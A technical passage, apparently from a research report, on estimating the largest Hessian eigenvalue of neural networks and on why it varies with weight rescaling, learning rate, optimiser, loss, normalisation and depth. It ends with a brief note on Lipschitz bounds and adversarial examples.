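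In a network the size of their 124-million-weight baseline, a starting vector spread evenly over all eigenvectors has only one part in 124 million of its squared length along the top one. If no eigenvalue is negative, the worst case for 15 steps is that all the other eigenvalues are about 0.57 times λmax, which gives an estimate of 59% of the true value. Real Hessians have few large eigenvalues and many small ones, so the error should normally be much smaller.

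Researchers who track λmax during training often save time with a warm start, starting each estimate from the eigenvector found at the previous measurement. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that one to three iterations are then generally enough, because the eigenvectors change slowly.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a small transformer, trained by gradient descent on the full dataset, for which this assumption failed. Farid measured how far λmax was above 2/η, the threshold beyond which gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable. Warm-started power iteration first gave estimates 2% to 7% above the threshold. Lanczos then gave estimates 5% to 14% above it, with eigenvector errors of only about 10⁻¹³.

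The largest eigenvalues formed a cluster. Between two and six exceeded the threshold at once, and their order changed at every training step. The top eigenvectors at consecutive steps were typically 86 degrees apart, so the warm start was nearly orthogonal to the eigenvector it was meant to find. A few multiplications can't correct that when the eigenvalues are this close together, so the resulting estimate is an average over the cluster.

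The choice of solver about doubled the reported excess over the threshold but changed the estimate of λmax by only a few per cent. This is typical when the largest eigenvalues are clustered, because the top eigenvector is then hard to find, but every direction spanned by the cluster's eigenvectors has a curvature close to λmax.

### Negative eigenvalues

Power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, provided that its absolute value is strictly larger than all the others, as *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021) notes. If the largest eigenvalue is 10 and the smallest is −12, it returns −12 instead of 10. The negative sign reveals the mistake if the code records v·Hv, but not if it records the length of Hv, which is 12.

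Power iteration can return a wrong estimate when the two eigenvalues largest in magnitude have opposite signs and are equal or nearly equal in size. For example, if they are 10 and −10 and the starting vector is an equal mix of their eigenvectors, the estimate v·Hv is zero at every step. A stopping rule that checks whether the estimate has stopped changing would then accept zero as the top eigenvalue.

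Such cases seem uncommon. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) found that the largest positive eigenvalue was always larger in magnitude than the negative ones in the networks it tested, while the 2024 study of Jacobian alignment occasionally got a negative eigenvalue. Shifting the spectrum fixes the problem. For example, adding 12 to every eigenvalue turns 10 and −12 into 22 and 0, so power iteration finds 22, and subtracting 12 gives the correct answer, 10. *On the Second-order Convergence Properties of Random Search Methods* (2021) uses a similar shift to find the most negative eigenvalue, applying power iteration to I − ηH. Lanczos approximates both ends of the spectrum, so it needs no shift.

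### Lost orthogonality in Lanczos

In exact arithmetic, each new Lanczos vector is perpendicular to all earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property, and the algorithm then produces spurious copies of eigenvalues it has already found, called ghost eigenvalues.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) keeps the vectors orthogonal by subtracting from each new one its components along all the previous ones. This requires storing every vector, and for a model with 70 billion weights, each vector takes 280 gigabytes in single precision. *HessFormer* (2025), which analysed a DeepSeek model of this size, could not go beyond ten iterations because the vectors lost orthogonality. As a compromise, Granziol and Juarev propose comparing each new vector only with the most recent ones.

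A ghost repeats an eigenvalue that the algorithm has already found, so it has little effect on the estimate of λmax. But it distorts the count of large eigenvalues, and it can look like a cluster at the top of the spectrum unless one checks that the eigenvectors differ.

### Rounding, kinks and missing derivatives

The finite-difference formula adds an error that depends on ε. It gives the average of Hv over the segment from θ − εv to θ + εv. If ε is too large, the curvature along the segment may differ from the curvature at θ, while if ε is too small, the two gradients are so similar that rounding errors dominate their difference.

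Granziol and Juarev bound the truncation error in the finite-difference estimate of Hv by a multiple of ε², where ε is the step size, and the rounding error by a multiple of the rounding precision divided by ε. In single precision, the best ε is about 0.001 to 0.01, and the typical error in Hv is about 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the best ε is about 0.1 and the error is about 10⁻². That error is only 0.1% of a λmax of 10, but it is as large as a λmax of 0.01.

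Averaging can also hide curvature. The function 0.001 sin(1,000w) has a curvature of up to 1,000, but its average curvature over a segment with ε = 0.01 is at most 54. The curvature at a point is more useful for studying infinitesimal changes to the weights, and the average for changes of the size that training makes.

Differentiating a ReLU network's loss twice misses the curvature that comes from the kinks, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. For example, a loss that averages ReLU(w − t) over 1,000 values of t spread evenly between 0 and 1 is very close to ½w² for w in that range. The curvature of ½w² is 1, but automatic differentiation of the loss returns 0, while a finite difference with ε = 0.1 returns about 1. With a single kink, however, the finite difference depends on ε. At the kink of |w| it equals 1/ε, so it is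 10 for ε = 0.1 and 1,000 for ε = 0.001.

Fast attention routines for transformers, such as Flash Attention, usually don't support second derivatives, as Kalra and colleagues point out, so differentiating twice fails. Gai and colleagues switched to a slower routine for their measurements, and Farid wrote out the attention formula explicitly. Both workarounds take more time and memory but don't bias the result.

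### Part of the data, and the wrong mode

The largest errors come from computing the Hessian on a small part of the training data. Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning*, tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. For each batch of 512 images, they found the 100 directions of highest curvature, then measured the curvature along the same directions on all the data. The curvature computed on the batch was about ten times the curvature on all the data.

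The batch Hessian is an unbiased estimate of the full Hessian, but its largest eigenvalue tends to overestimate λmax on average, because part of the curvature in the batch's sharpest directions comes from the particular images in it. For example, if one of two training examples has curvature 10 along the first axis only and the other has curvature 10 along the second axis only, each Hessian has a largest eigenvalue of 10, but their average has a largest eigenvalue of 5.

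This bias is bounded if no single example contributes negative curvature, as in the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian that Tatzel and colleagues mainly used. The λmax of a batch of B examples is then at most N/B times that of all N examples, or 98 times for 512 out of 50,000. The tenfold gap they measured may overstate the error in λmax, because the full dataset's top direction may not be among the batch's highest-curvature directions.

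Larger batches reduced the bias. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) found that a fixed 5% of its training set, or 2,500 images, gave leading eigenvalues close to those of the full set. Standard solvers assume that the matrix doesn't change, so the sample has to stay the same for every Hessian-vector product. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) analyses a version of power iteration that allows the batch to change between steps. Its error bound has one term for the limited number of steps and another for noise in the curvature, so running more steps doesn't help once the noise term dominates.

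A second batch can be used to check an estimate of λmax from a single batch. The λmax of a single batch is on average at least as large as the true λmax. The curvature along that batch's top eigenvector, measured on an independent batch, is on average no larger than the true λmax. The true λmax therefore lies between the two averages.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, makes the Hessian change between Hessian-vector products even when the data stay the same. Tatzel and colleagues removed it from their network for this reason. Batch normalisation defines different functions of the weights in training and test modes, so the curvatures measured in the two modes are both correct but can't be compared. For example, if a single positive weight w is followed by batch normalisation, doubling w in training mode also doubles the standard deviation that the layer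 divides by. The output and the loss therefore stay the same, and the curvature is zero (ignoring the small constant ε in the denominator). In test mode the stored standard deviation is fixed, so changing w changes the output and the curvature is generally not zero.

### Critical sharpness

Iterative solvers can need hundreds of products, and most studies of λmax have therefore used networks with only about 10 million weights. Kalra and colleagues propose a cheaper quantity, critical sharpness, which needs no second derivatives at all. Let η_c be the smallest step size at which a step along the current training update increases the loss. The critical sharpness is

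λ_c = 2/η_c.

The search for η_c first doubles or halves a trial step size until it finds one value that lowers the loss and one that raises it. It then repeatedly halves the interval between them until the two values differ by less than about 6%. When the search starts from the previous estimate, it takes five or six forward passes, which only evaluate the loss.

The link to the Hessian comes from the Taylor approximation. For plain gradient descent, a step of size η changes the loss by about −η‖g‖² + ½η² g·Hg, which becomes positive when η exceeds 2‖g‖²/(g·Hg). Critical sharpness is therefore approximately

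g·Hg / ‖g‖² = Σ cᵢ²λᵢ / Σ cᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector i. This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each, so it can't exceed λmax. If 1% of the squared gradient lies along a direction with curvature 100 and the rest along flat directions, the average is 1.

In the two-weight example, the gradient is (3, 2), almost exactly along the top eigenvector, so the weighted average is 13.92, close to the λmax of 13.93. The loss starts to rise at η = 1/6, so the critical sharpness is 12. This is lower than λmax because the loss isn't exactly quadratic over a step of that size.

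Larger gaps between critical sharpness and λmax occur in practice. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which η_c reached 40/λmax, so critical sharpness was one-twentieth of λmax. When they trained a small network on all of CIFAR-10 at once, λmax rose steadily from early in training, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. With smaller batches, both rose gradually.

Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness in published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. It fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pretraining and through a second training stage on more specialised text. These values are approximate because the batches were about 60 times smaller than in the original training and the internal state of the optimiser, AdamW, was unavailable, so they rebuilt it over 100 steps without changing the weights.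 Because AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, the result approximates a weighted average of eigenvalues of a rescaled Hessian. It can show a trend within one model, but its size isn't comparable with an ordinary λmax.

### Random perturbations and closed-form bounds

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every weight of a language model. They measure how much its next-token probabilities change using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For small noise, the average divergence is proportional to the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix. It therefore reflects the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and many small eigenvalues may dominate that sum.

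The proxy closely followed the true λmax across the training checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million weights. Rofin and colleagues then used it on models with 1 to 8 billion weights, where this check was not feasible. In most of their tests, the proxy rose as the learning rate fell, but it did not in a short training run designed to test this directly. They suspect that the run was too short or that its different training data affected the result. Agreement on one small model supports using the proxy to follow that model over time, but gives little evidence about whether it can rank different architectures.

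Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, derive a formula that bounds λmax from above. If μ is the mean of the Hessian's D eigenvalues and s is their standard deviation, then

λmax ≤ μ + s√(D − 1).

Both quantities can be computed from the traces of H and H², without finding any eigenvalue. Omae and colleagues expressed these traces in terms of the weights and training data for two-class networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. They compared the bound with numerically computed eigenvalues for networks with three hidden neurons.

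The bound is exact if one eigenvalue is positive and all the others are zero. If k eigenvalues are equal and far more are zero, the bound is too large by a factor of about √k, or 3.2 for ten equal eigenvalues. Unlike power iteration and Lanczos, it can't miss the direction of greatest curvature, but the explicit formulas don't cover deep networks or ReLUs.

### Can estimation error explain differences of several orders of magnitude?

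Two sensible calculations of λmax that use the same data, mode and weights are unlikely to differ by several orders of magnitude. Unfinished iterations and clustered eigenvalues usually cause errors of a few per cent, and even the unfavourable 15-step example above underestimated the true value by less than half. A near tie between positive and negative eigenvalues can cause a much larger error, but a Lanczos run would reveal it. A Hessian-vector product differentiates the whole network at once, so errors should not multiply from layer to layer as they do in the product bound on the Lipschitz constant.

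Small samples are the main exception. Estimating λmax on a batch of 512 examples can plausibly change the result by a factor of ten, and for a single image out of 50,000 the theoretical limit is a factor of 50,000. If a paper reports λmax without the number of examples, readers can't rule out that a small sample affected the value.

Estimates of λmax can also differ when the estimation method stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* (2019) reports inconsistent values across repeated runs of the same training configuration. The values became roughly consistent once the Hessian was made insensitive to rescalings of the weights, which suggests that the variation came from the parameterisation rather than the eigenvalue solver.

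## Why the top Hessian eigenvalue differs so much between networks

Two networks can compute the same function and still have λmax values a million times apart, even when both values are computed exactly on all the training data. Part of the variation comes from how the weights represent the function. The rest comes from training, especially the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent.

### Rescaling the weights

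Suppose the earlier network with weights a and b has one training example, with input 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits the example exactly, and λmax is then a² + b².

| a | b | λmax | Rise in loss after the worst step of length 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.00005 |
| 1000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 |

The function is the same in all three rows. In the last row, a step of 0.001 is enough to double b, which doubles the output.

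Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can raise λmax without limit in any ReLU network, at any minimum where the Hessian H isn't zero. Multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α changes the Hessian to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight. At such a minimum, H has at least one positive diagonal entry, γ. The rescaling turns γ into γ/α² if it belongs to a first-layer weight and α²γ if it belongs to a second-layer weight. Since no diagonal entry can exceed λmax, a small enough α in the first case or a large enough α in the second pushes λmax above any chosen number.

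In deeper networks, one rescaling can raise most of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues at once. The rescaling divides the weights of every layer but the smallest by β, and scales up the smallest layer's weights to keep the network's output the same. Curvature in all the other layers then grows by a factor of β². Counting the large eigenvalues instead of using only the top one therefore doesn't avoid the effect of rescaling.

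Two other measures of sharpness also fail. One is the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low. In the example, the weights with ab between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip of infinite area, and Dinh and colleagues show that the volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The other is the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. At a = 0.01 and b = 100, a step of 0.01 can set a to zero, which makes the network output 0 for every input.

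Rescaling can lower λmax only so far, because a² + b² is never less than 2ab, which is 2 here. Changing the units of the weights can lower it indefinitely. For example, some networks store weights u and multiply them by 1/√n in every forward pass, where n is the layer's width. The curvature with respect to u is n times smaller than with respect to u/√n, the weights the network uses, so for a width of 1,024 it is 1,024 times smaller.

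The imbalance between the trained weights depends on where training starts. With very small steps, gradient descent on the example loss keeps a² − b² constant. Starting from a = b = 0.1, it ends at a = b = 1, with λmax = 2. Starting from a = 1000 and b = 0, it ends with a still close to 1000 and λmax close to a million. Standard initialisations give neighbouring layers similar scales, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large imbalance. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also pushes layers toward balance, because a = b = 1 has the smallest a² + b² of all exact fits.

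### Measures that ignore rescaling

One response to Dinh and colleagues is to measure the effect of relative changes to the weights. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* uses the adaptive Hessian,

diag(|w|) H diag(|w|),

where diag(|w|) is a diagonal matrix with the absolute values of the weights. Rescaling divides the rows and columns of H by the same factors by which it multiplies the weights, so the factors cancel. In the two-weight example, every entry of the adaptive Hessian is (ab)² = 1, and its top eigenvalue is 2 for all three rows of the table above. The cancellation also works when each neuron has its own factor.

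Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, works in a similar way. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) describes it as a rescaled trace of the Hessian. The measure multiplies the curvature of one layer by the squared size of that layer's weights, which gives a² × b² = 1 in the example.

Other measures remove the symmetry by choosing one representative from all the rescaled versions of a network. Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, take the version with the smallest Hessian trace. If T_d is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for layer d, multiplying that layer's weights by α_d changes T_d to T_d/α_d². The α's must multiply to 1, so the product of the T_d stays fixed. A sum of positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are all equal, so for D layers without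 biases the minimum is

D × (T₁ × ⋯ × T_D)^(1/D).

In the example, T₁ = b² and T₂ = a², so the minimum sharpness is 2ab = 2. The formula needs no search over scales. Ibayashi and colleagues also found a fast way to compute the traces, which took 0.33 seconds instead of 21 for a convolutional network and 1,000 examples.

Minimum sharpness allows only one rescaling factor per layer, so rescaling a single neuron can still change it. The earlier network for |x|, with training examples at x = 1 and x = −1 and the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)² averaged over both, has a minimum sharpness of 2. Rescaling one neuron by a factor of 1,000 raises this to about 1,000 but doesn't change the adaptive Hessian.

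The adaptive Hessian's top eigenvalue can still differ between networks that compute the same function. As *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* points out, rescaling isn't the only way to change the weights without changing the function. For example, suppose two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x). Output weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) give the same function, but if the network fits a single example at x = 1, the adaptive Hessian's top eigenvalue is 2 with the first pair and 1 with the second.

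Even with these measures, studying gradient descent requires λmax. An optimiser updates the stored weights directly, so the unadjusted curvature determines which step sizes are stable.

### The learning rate and the edge of stability

Consider gradient descent on the quadratic loss ½λw². The gradient is λw, so a step with learning rate η changes w to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

If λ is greater than 2/η, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, which is below −1, so w changes sign at every step and grows without limit. For a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8 and w shrinks towards zero, while a learning rate of 0.11 gives −1.2 and w diverges. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges if λmax exceeds 2/η.

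Because a network's loss isn't quadratic, λmax changes as the weights move. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* tracked λmax while training networks by gradient descent on the full training set. While λmax was below 2/η, it tended to rise, a pattern the paper calls progressive sharpening. It then levelled off at or just above 2/η, in a phase called the edge of stability, while the loss kept falling unevenly. The pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalisation, and in a transformer trained on text.

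One of the networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and was trained with a learning rate of 0.01. When λmax passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector. The oscillations were at first too small to affect the loss, but after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The network then recovered and the loss continued to fall, whereas on a quadratic loss the oscillations would have kept growing.

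Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, cite an explanation by Damian and colleagues based on the third derivatives of the loss. An oscillation of size s along the top eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λmax s². This extra loss is smaller where λmax is smaller, so gradient descent also moves the weights towards lower λmax. Once λmax is below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and λmax can rise again.

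The learning rate can therefore determine λmax. If training raises λmax far enough, it settles near 200 for η = 0.01 and near 20,000 for η = 0.0001. In the 2021 experiments, cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training made λmax immediately start rising again, and it stopped at about 300. Before a run reaches its threshold, however, the learning rate often matters little. In many of the networks, runs with different learning rates had the same λmax at equal values of η times the number of steps.

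λmax reaches the threshold 2/η only if the network sharpens enough during training. The paper also trained a VGG network, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to infinitely small steps, and its λmax rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At η = 0.0001 the threshold is 20,000, so λmax would peak near 2,228 without reaching it. At η = 0.16 the threshold is 12.5, about 1/180 of that peak. Training took 329 steps at η = 0.16, whereas any learning rate that keeps λmax below the threshold throughout would need more than 16,000.

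In the two-weight example, the learning rate can change λmax without changing the final function. Suppose training starts at a = 5 and b = 0.21, where λmax is about 25. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200, and the weights settle at a nearby exact fit with λmax still about 25. With η = 0.1, the threshold is only 20, so the error changes sign at every step and grows for about a dozen steps. The weights then settle at an exact fit with λmax of about 13.

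This final value is well below the threshold of 20. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that such a gap is common in simple problems like matrix factorisation, whereas in deep networks λmax usually ends just below 2/η. In a deep network, continued sharpening pushes λmax back up after each drop. Nothing comparable raises it in the two-weight loss near an exact fit.

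### Momentum and Adam

Most optimisers modify plain gradient descent, and this changes the threshold. With momentum, each step also includes a part of the previous steps, set by β, which is often 0.9. The table gives the thresholds for a learning rate of 0.01.

| Method | Threshold for λmax | With η = 0.01, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β) / ((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |
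| Heavy-ball momentum | (2 + 2β) / η | 380 |
| Heavy-ball momentum with averaged gradients | (2 + 2β) / ((1 − β)η) | 3,800 |

The last two methods differ only in convention: the averaged version multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, so at β = 0.9 the same learning rate produces steps ten times smaller. If a paper gives the learning rate and the momentum but not the convention, the threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten. Weight decay changes the threshold far less. Kalra and colleagues show that a decay strength of γ lowers the threshold for plain gradient descent from 2/η to 2/η − γ. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, it falls from 200 to 199.9.

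Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, uses averaged momentum and divides each weight's step by the recent root-mean-square size of that weight's gradient. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the relevant curvature is the top eigenvalue of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), called the preconditioned sharpness. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* that, with full-batch training, the preconditioned sharpness typically settles at the threshold in the last row of the table. For β = 0.9, this threshold is 38/η, or 380,000 at a learning rate η of 0.0001. At extremely small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes settled below the threshold.

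The λmax that this threshold allows depends on Adam's divisors. If all divisors are 0.001, a preconditioned sharpness of 380,000 corresponds to λmax = 380. If they rise to 0.01, training is stable up to λmax = 3,800. The divisors rise when the weights start to oscillate along a sharp direction, because their gradients grow, and larger divisors shorten Adam's steps. In most of Cohen and colleagues' runs, λmax kept rising after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off. When they froze the divisors partway through training and retrained the network with those fixed values, λmax largely stopped rising at the threshold. Adam can therefore move into sharper regions by continually adjusting its step sizes. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this ability, together with the higher threshold from momentum, may explain why Adam is so forgiving to use.

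Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment where a VGG network trained with an adaptive optimiser had 40 times the λmax of the same network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They also cite a comparison where vision transformers trained with Adam were far sharper than a ResNet trained with SGD. Both the architecture and the optimiser differ in that comparison, so we can't tell from it which caused the difference in sharpness.

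### Batch size and learning-rate schedules

For SGD, no simple formula gives the value at which λmax settles. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* trained one network with a range of batch sizes. With large batches, λmax rose to 2/η, as in full-batch training. Smaller batches gave a lower λmax. With batches of eight examples and cross-entropy loss, λmax fell during most of training.

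A possible reason is that stability depends on the batches SGD uses. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes work by Andreyev and Beneventano, who found that SGD operates near a limit on "batch sharpness", the curvature along the gradients of individual batches. Since single batches tend to overstate the full-data curvature, this limit could keep λmax well below 2/η, and lower still for smaller batches.

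Instability along the top eigenvector also seems to limit λmax under SGD. The 2021 paper describes an experiment in which Jastrzębski and colleagues removed the part of each SGD step along the top eigenvector, and λmax rose more than usual.

The learning rate is rarely constant in practice. Kalra and colleagues trained small language models with a schedule that raises the learning rate, holds it steady and then lowers it. The preconditioned sharpness fell in the first phase, stayed at the threshold in the second and rose in the third. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak raises the threshold tenfold, and lowering it to zero removes the limit. Kalra and colleagues had therefore expected sharpness to rise steadily in OLMo-2, whose learning rate falls throughout training after a short warm-up. Two checkpoints from different points in the same run's schedule can thus have very different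 λmax values.

### The loss function and the network's confidence

The Hessian of the loss is the sum of two parts. For a network with a single output z, the larger part is usually the Gauss–Newton matrix,

(1/n) Σ ℓ″(zᵢ) gᵢ gᵢᵀ,

where n is the number of examples, ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and gᵢ is the gradient of the output for example i with respect to the weights. The other part involves the second derivatives of the output itself.

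For the squared loss ½(z − y)², ℓ″ is always 1. For two-class cross-entropy, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class.

| p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The factor p(1 − p) falls about a hundredfold between p = 0.99 and p = 0.9999. With more than two classes, a matrix replaces it, with diagonal entries p(1 − p) and off-diagonal entries −pq, where p and q are the probabilities of two different classes. This matrix also shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident.

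A network can become this confident just by scaling up its last layer. Doubling the last layer's weights and bias doubles the logits, which raises p from 0.99 to 0.9999. The gradients with respect to the earlier layers also double, so their squares grow fourfold. For a single example, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix therefore falls by a factor of about 24 to 97.

Because of this effect, λmax changes differently during training under the two losses. In the 2021 experiments, λmax under cross-entropy usually dropped near the end of training, once the network classified most examples correctly and their margins were growing. There was no such drop under squared loss. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes from cars shows that the drop comes from ℓ″. Its λmax fell, while the top eigenvalue of the same matrix without the ℓ″ factors kept rising until the end of training.

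A few uncertain examples can limit the fall. If 99 of 100 examples have p = 0.9999 and the last has p = 0.5, the average factor is 0.0026, or 26 times what it would be if all 100 had p = 0.9999. Wrong or ambiguous labels in the training data may therefore keep λmax high even when the network is confident about nearly all the other examples.

### Normalisation layers

In training mode, batch normalisation cancels any change in the scale of the preceding layer's weights, apart from the effect of the small constant ε. The loss is therefore the same at w and αw for any positive α. Differentiating ℓ(αw) = ℓ(w) twice gives α²H(αw) = H(w), so

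H(αw) = H(w)/α².

When a loss depends only on the direction of a weight vector, its curvature in those weights is inversely proportional to the vector's squared length. For example, suppose the loss for a two-dimensional weight vector w is ½φ², where φ is the vector's angle from the best direction. At φ = 0, a sideways step of length t changes the angle by about t/‖w‖ and raises the loss by about ½t²/‖w‖², so λmax is 1/‖w‖². It is 1 for a vector of length 1 and 0.01 for a vector of length 10.

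Dinh and colleagues make a similar argument for weight normalisation, which writes a weight vector as a separate scale times v/‖v‖. The length of v has no effect on the function, so changing it can make the curvature with respect to v arbitrarily large or small. ReLU rescaling, by contrast, makes one layer flatter only by making another sharper.

The factor 1/α² applies only to the weights whose length doesn't matter. Other weights, such as those of a final layer without normalisation, keep their curvature, and the top eigenvector may lie mostly among them. The adaptive Hessian also corrects for this symmetry, because its two factors of |w| together grow by α², cancelling the 1/α².

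Training changes the length of these weights even though the function doesn't depend on it. The loss is constant along the direction of w, so its gradient is perpendicular to w, and every plain gradient step makes w slightly longer, which tends to lower λmax. Weight decay shortens w and raises λmax, whereas in ReLU layers without normalisation it lowers λmax by balancing the layers. Weight decay also keeps the logits smaller, which keeps p(1 − p) larger. Both mechanisms are consistent with a result by Granziol, cited by MacDonald and colleagues, that networks trained with cross-entropy reached sharper minima with weight decay than without it.

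Networks with batch normalisation still reach the edge of stability, but measuring λmax only at the weights after each step can miss this. In the 2021 experiments with very small learning rates, λmax at those weights sometimes levelled off below 2/η, while λmax at points between consecutive steps was just above 2/η. When networks with batch normalisation were trained with squared loss, λmax was sometimes very high at the start and dropped sharply as soon as training began.

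### Depth and width

Deeper networks can have a larger λmax even when their layers are balanced. Consider L weights in a chain, with output w₁w₂⋯w_L and loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L − 1)². At an exact fit, the derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is 1/wᵢ, so λmax is the sum of the 1/wᵢ². The product of these terms is 1, so their sum has a minimum of L, reached when every weight has absolute value 1. The smallest possible λmax is therefore 2 for two layers and 50 for fifty layers, although both networks compute the same function.

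Marion and Chizat prove a version of this for linear networks with weight matrices and a single output. Let w* be the vector of coefficients of the best linear function and a the average squared input along the direction of w*. With the loss written as ½ times the mean squared error, the smallest λmax of any network that computes this function is at least

‖w*‖^(2 − 2/L) × L × a.

The paper's upper bound on the smallest λmax also grows linearly with depth for deep networks, and it equals the lower bound if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal mean squares. If ‖w*‖ = 10 and a = 1, the formula gives 20 for two layers and about 4,560 for fifty. Rescaling can make λmax arbitrarily large.

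They also show that with infinitely small steps, more examples than input dimensions and a suitable initialisation, training ends with λmax at most a constant times the lowest value in this range. The constant depends mainly on the data and not on width or depth. Training leaves the layers with approximately equal norms, so it avoids the solutions with very unequal norms that rescaling could produce.

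Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle at a solution where λmax is above 2/η, so the smallest λmax of any solution limits the usable learning rate. In Marion and Chizat's experiments, training succeeded below this limit and failed above it at every depth they tested. Below it, λmax ended close to its minimum in networks that started with small weights and near 2/η in networks that started with large weights. All of these networks had learned the same linear function, so the difference in λmax came only from their weights.

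Non-linear networks show a similar trend with depth. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* compared networks with one to four hidden layers, using steps small enough to avoid instability. λmax rose more in deeper networks, in narrower networks, and with larger training sets.

MacDonald and colleagues argue that λmax rises during training because the layers' input-output Jacobians grow. The Gauss–Newton matrix contains these Jacobians for every layer except the first, because a change to one layer's weights passes through all later layers. The Jacobians grow because a network that starts out nearly flat has to become steeper to fit training examples with different targets. Consistent with this, λmax rose more when the targets were moved further apart. In the two-weight example with target y, balanced weights give λmax = 2y, so doubling the target doubles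 λmax.

Moving the inputs closer together also forces the network to become steeper, but it didn't necessarily raise λmax. MacDonald and colleagues attribute this to other factors in the Gauss–Newton matrix, and they don't claim that Jacobians and λmax are linked in every case.

### How the causes combine

The effects of these causes don't simply multiply. If two networks of different depths both train at the edge of stability with the same learning rate η, λmax settles near 2/η in both, although the deeper one might have become much sharper with a smaller learning rate. This limit applies only during training, so rescaling a finished network can still raise its λmax to any value.

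| Cause | Example | Effect on λmax | Does the network's function change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling between layers | (a, b) from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) | 500,000 times higher; no upper limit | No |
| Units of the stored weights | Separate factor of 1/√n, with n = 1,024 | Up to 1,024 times lower | No |
| Learning rate | From 0.01 to 0.0001 | Up to 100 times higher | Usually |
| Momentum | β = 0.9 instead of none | Threshold 0.7 to 19 times as high | Usually |
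| Adaptive optimiser | VGG, compared with SGD | 40 times higher | Usually |
| Batch size | Small instead of large batches | Lower; no simple formula | Usually |
| Learning-rate schedule | Decay to a tenth of the peak | Up to 10 times higher | Usually |
| Confidence under cross-entropy | p from 0.99 to 0.9999 | Up to about 100 times lower | Yes, but predicted classes can stay the same |
| Length of normalised weights | 10 times longer | Up to 100 times lower | No, apart from the effect of ε |
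| Depth of a balanced linear network | From 2 to 50 layers, with ‖w*‖ = 1 | 25 times higher | Not necessarily |

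## What Lipschitz bounds say about adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is a misclassified input that differs only slightly from a correctly classified one. In an image, the difference can be too small to see. Brau et al. report that Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. discovered such inputs independently. Szegedy et al. also computed upper bounds on their networks' Lipschitz constants, found large values, and offered these as a preliminary explanation. The large bounds are weak support for that explanation because the true constants may be much smaller. However, a small upper bound can prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input.

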